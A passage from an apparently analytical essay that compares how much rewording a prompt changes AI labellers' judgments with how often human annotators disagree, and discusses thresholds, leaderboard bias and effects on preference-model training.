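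The paper also reports that these choices multiply the ordinary sampling variance by 13 to 15 for people, and by 77 and 111 for models. This comparison is unfair to the models because their figures include the effect of switching between models, while the human figures include only the effect of layout.

People and models shifted in opposite directions, however the ratio is calculated. Asking both questions together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 points. For the models, asking them together with the question about offensive language first raised that share by 2.7 points. A developer therefore can't use an experiment on people to predict how a model will react.

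### Published figures for preferences

The best estimate of the wording effect on preference labels is the average excess flip rate of 4.5% from Bellibatlu and colleagues. The table shows this rate divided by several human disagreement rates and lists how the conditions differ.

| Human baseline | People disagree on | Ratio | Items | Answer options | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | 28% | 0.16 | Summaries instead of chatbot answers | Nine-point scale, indifference left out | Disputed pairs kept |
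| InstructGPT, 2022, screened contractors | 27% | 0.17 | Different prompts and models | Rankings of 4 to 9 responses | Disputed pairs kept |
| MT-Bench, 2023 | 29% | 0.16 | Same collection, but many more pairs | Ties allowed, converted to coin flips | Disputed pairs kept |
| The 130 MT-Bench pairs in *JudgeSense* | About 14% | 0.32 | Same pairs | Ties allowed | Same filter |

The last row comes closest to a fair comparison, and its ratio is twice the others. Bellibatlu and colleagues dropped 607 comparisons that had too few decisive votes or no clear majority. This removed many of the comparisons that people dispute, so a human baseline from the full collection makes the wording effect look too small.

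They don't report how often people disagreed on the remaining 130 pairs, but their figures allow an estimate. Votes were unanimous on 98 pairs, and the winner's lead averaged 86% of the votes over all 130, so the lead on the other 32 must average about 43%. That fits a mix of two-to-one and three-to-one votes. Two of the voters on such a pair would disagree about 57% of the time, which comes to about 14% over all 130 pairs. This estimate assumes that every vote picked a winner. New voters would probably disagree somewhat more often, because the filter tends to keep pairs on which the original voters happened to agree.

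The 4.5% excludes the labellers' random variation, but the 14% includes people's accidental errors, so the corrected ratio on these pairs could be well above 0.32. For single labellers, the raw share of labels that changed with rewording was 0.4% for Gemma 4 31B, 10.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 15.4% for Llama 4 Scout. Rewording the question changed Llama 4 Scout's label about as often as replacing one voter with another would have.

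The rates of diverging preferences that Zhang and colleagues report, 39% for MultiPref and 24% for HelpSteer2, can't serve as a baseline because they measure splits within a panel of three to five people rather than disagreement between two people.

The 25% of majority verdicts that changed in *The Coin Flip Judge?* is not directly comparable to the usual human baseline of 30%. That test compared majorities over 20 runs, while the human baseline compares single labels. It also used only close pairs and changed more than the wording.

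### Why a ratio below one doesn't settle the matter

Judgments vary from person to person, but a developer usually applies one wording to every label. Suppose two people disagree on 30% of pairs, and a rewording flips only 2% of labels, all towards caution. If a different randomly chosen person labels each of 100,000 pairs, the share of cautious labels will typically differ from the population's share by about 0.1 percentage points. The rewording moves the share by 2 points, and collecting more labels doesn't reduce that shift.

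Messing's leaderboard simulation shows this pattern once it includes human voters. The table gives the expected gain in rating points from publishing only the best of 27 chatbot versions.

| Who decides the comparisons | Median of 163 comparisons per chatbot | Projection to 3,464 comparisons per chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 45 points | 10 points |
| One AI labeller, one prompt | 56 points | 41 points |
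| Three AI labellers, five prompts | 32 points | 7 points |

With few comparisons, luck can raise a score by almost the same amount whether the labels come from human voters or a single AI labeller. As the number of comparisons grows, the luck from human voting mostly averages out, but most of the error from using a single labeller and prompt remains. The choice of labeller accounts for the largest share of that error, so the 41 points overstate the effect of wording.

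Differences between annotators don't always average out. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people rated the emojis that language models chose for various sentences. Leaving out one person changed the top-ranked model in two of three cases, and Claude 3 Haiku's rank varied from first to last. With three annotators, reliability would not have reached the usual threshold of 0.8 however many items they rated, whereas 27 annotators would have reached it with the existing 290 items. A developer who hires three people to label a whole dataset builds their habits into the labels, much as using a single wording builds in that wording's effects.

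### What counts as large or small?

Researchers have so far used fixed thresholds. Weng and colleagues decided in advance that an excess flip rate above 5 percentage points would matter in practice. Bellibatlu and colleagues used 2 points, and note that only their coherence task would have passed with a threshold of 5. The 4.5% average for preferences is large by the 2-point standard but not by the 5-point one. A threshold should depend on what the labels are for, and neither of these does.

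When someone acts on a single label, for example by blocking a response, how people split on that particular pair matters more than the overall ratio. A developer should therefore compare the two corrected rates separately for agreed and disputed pairs. On pairs where people mostly agree, I would call the wording effect large if rewording the principle adds more disagreement than a second person would.

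For an important label, it is simpler to run several wordings and, if the answers differ, ask a person. The labeller's confidence can help choose which labels to check. Reiter and colleagues compared tweets whose labels changed between designs with tweets whose labels didn't. In about 93% of these comparisons, GPT-5.4 was less confident about the tweet whose label changed. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was about 70%. They warn against relying on confidence instead of testing several designs. This is sensible, partly because the confidence scores also depend on the design. Putting six tweets in a prompt lowered average confidence about offensive language by 6.6 points.

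For an average score, the right measure of wording effects is how far the score moves between wordings. This movement should be small compared with the score's other uncertainty and with the difference the developer wants to detect. Human disagreement is not a good yardstick for it. If the standard deviation between wordings is half the ordinary standard error, it widens the confidence interval by about 12%, which is usually tolerable. If it is three times the standard error, the interval should be more than three times as wide. In the study by Reiter and colleagues, the margin for the share of offensive tweets was ±1.5 points from sampling alone and ±11.1 points when reruns and task design were included.

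Anand calculated how large a difference in win rate between two chatbots has to be to stand out from the noise. With one labeller and 500 questions, and with each pair of responses shown in both orders, the difference has to be about 10 percentage points. The median improvement in 53 published comparisons was 7 points. At that precision, a rewording that moves the difference by one point hardly matters, but it would matter to a developer with enough questions and labellers to detect a 2-point improvement.

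When the labels are used for training, the direction of the flips matters more than their number. Suppose people split evenly between frank and cautious responses to a type of question, so the preference model learns to score both the same. If a rewording flips 5% of the labels, all towards caution, the cautious responses win 55% of the time and the model scores them 0.2 points higher. The chatbot then learns to be cautious on questions where people had no overall preference. This effect is large even though 5% is only a sixth of the usual human disagreement.

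The most direct test is to train several preference models and count how often they disagree about new pairs. Two models trained on labels from different wordings would show the total effect, and two trained on reruns of one wording would show how much of it is noise. Two more, trained on labels from separate groups of people, would show how much human disagreement matters by comparison. Lee and colleagues and Ding and colleagues trained chatbots on labels from different instructions, but those instructions differed in content. Reiter and colleagues trained no models on their labels, so it is unknown whether the differences they found would also appear between trained models.
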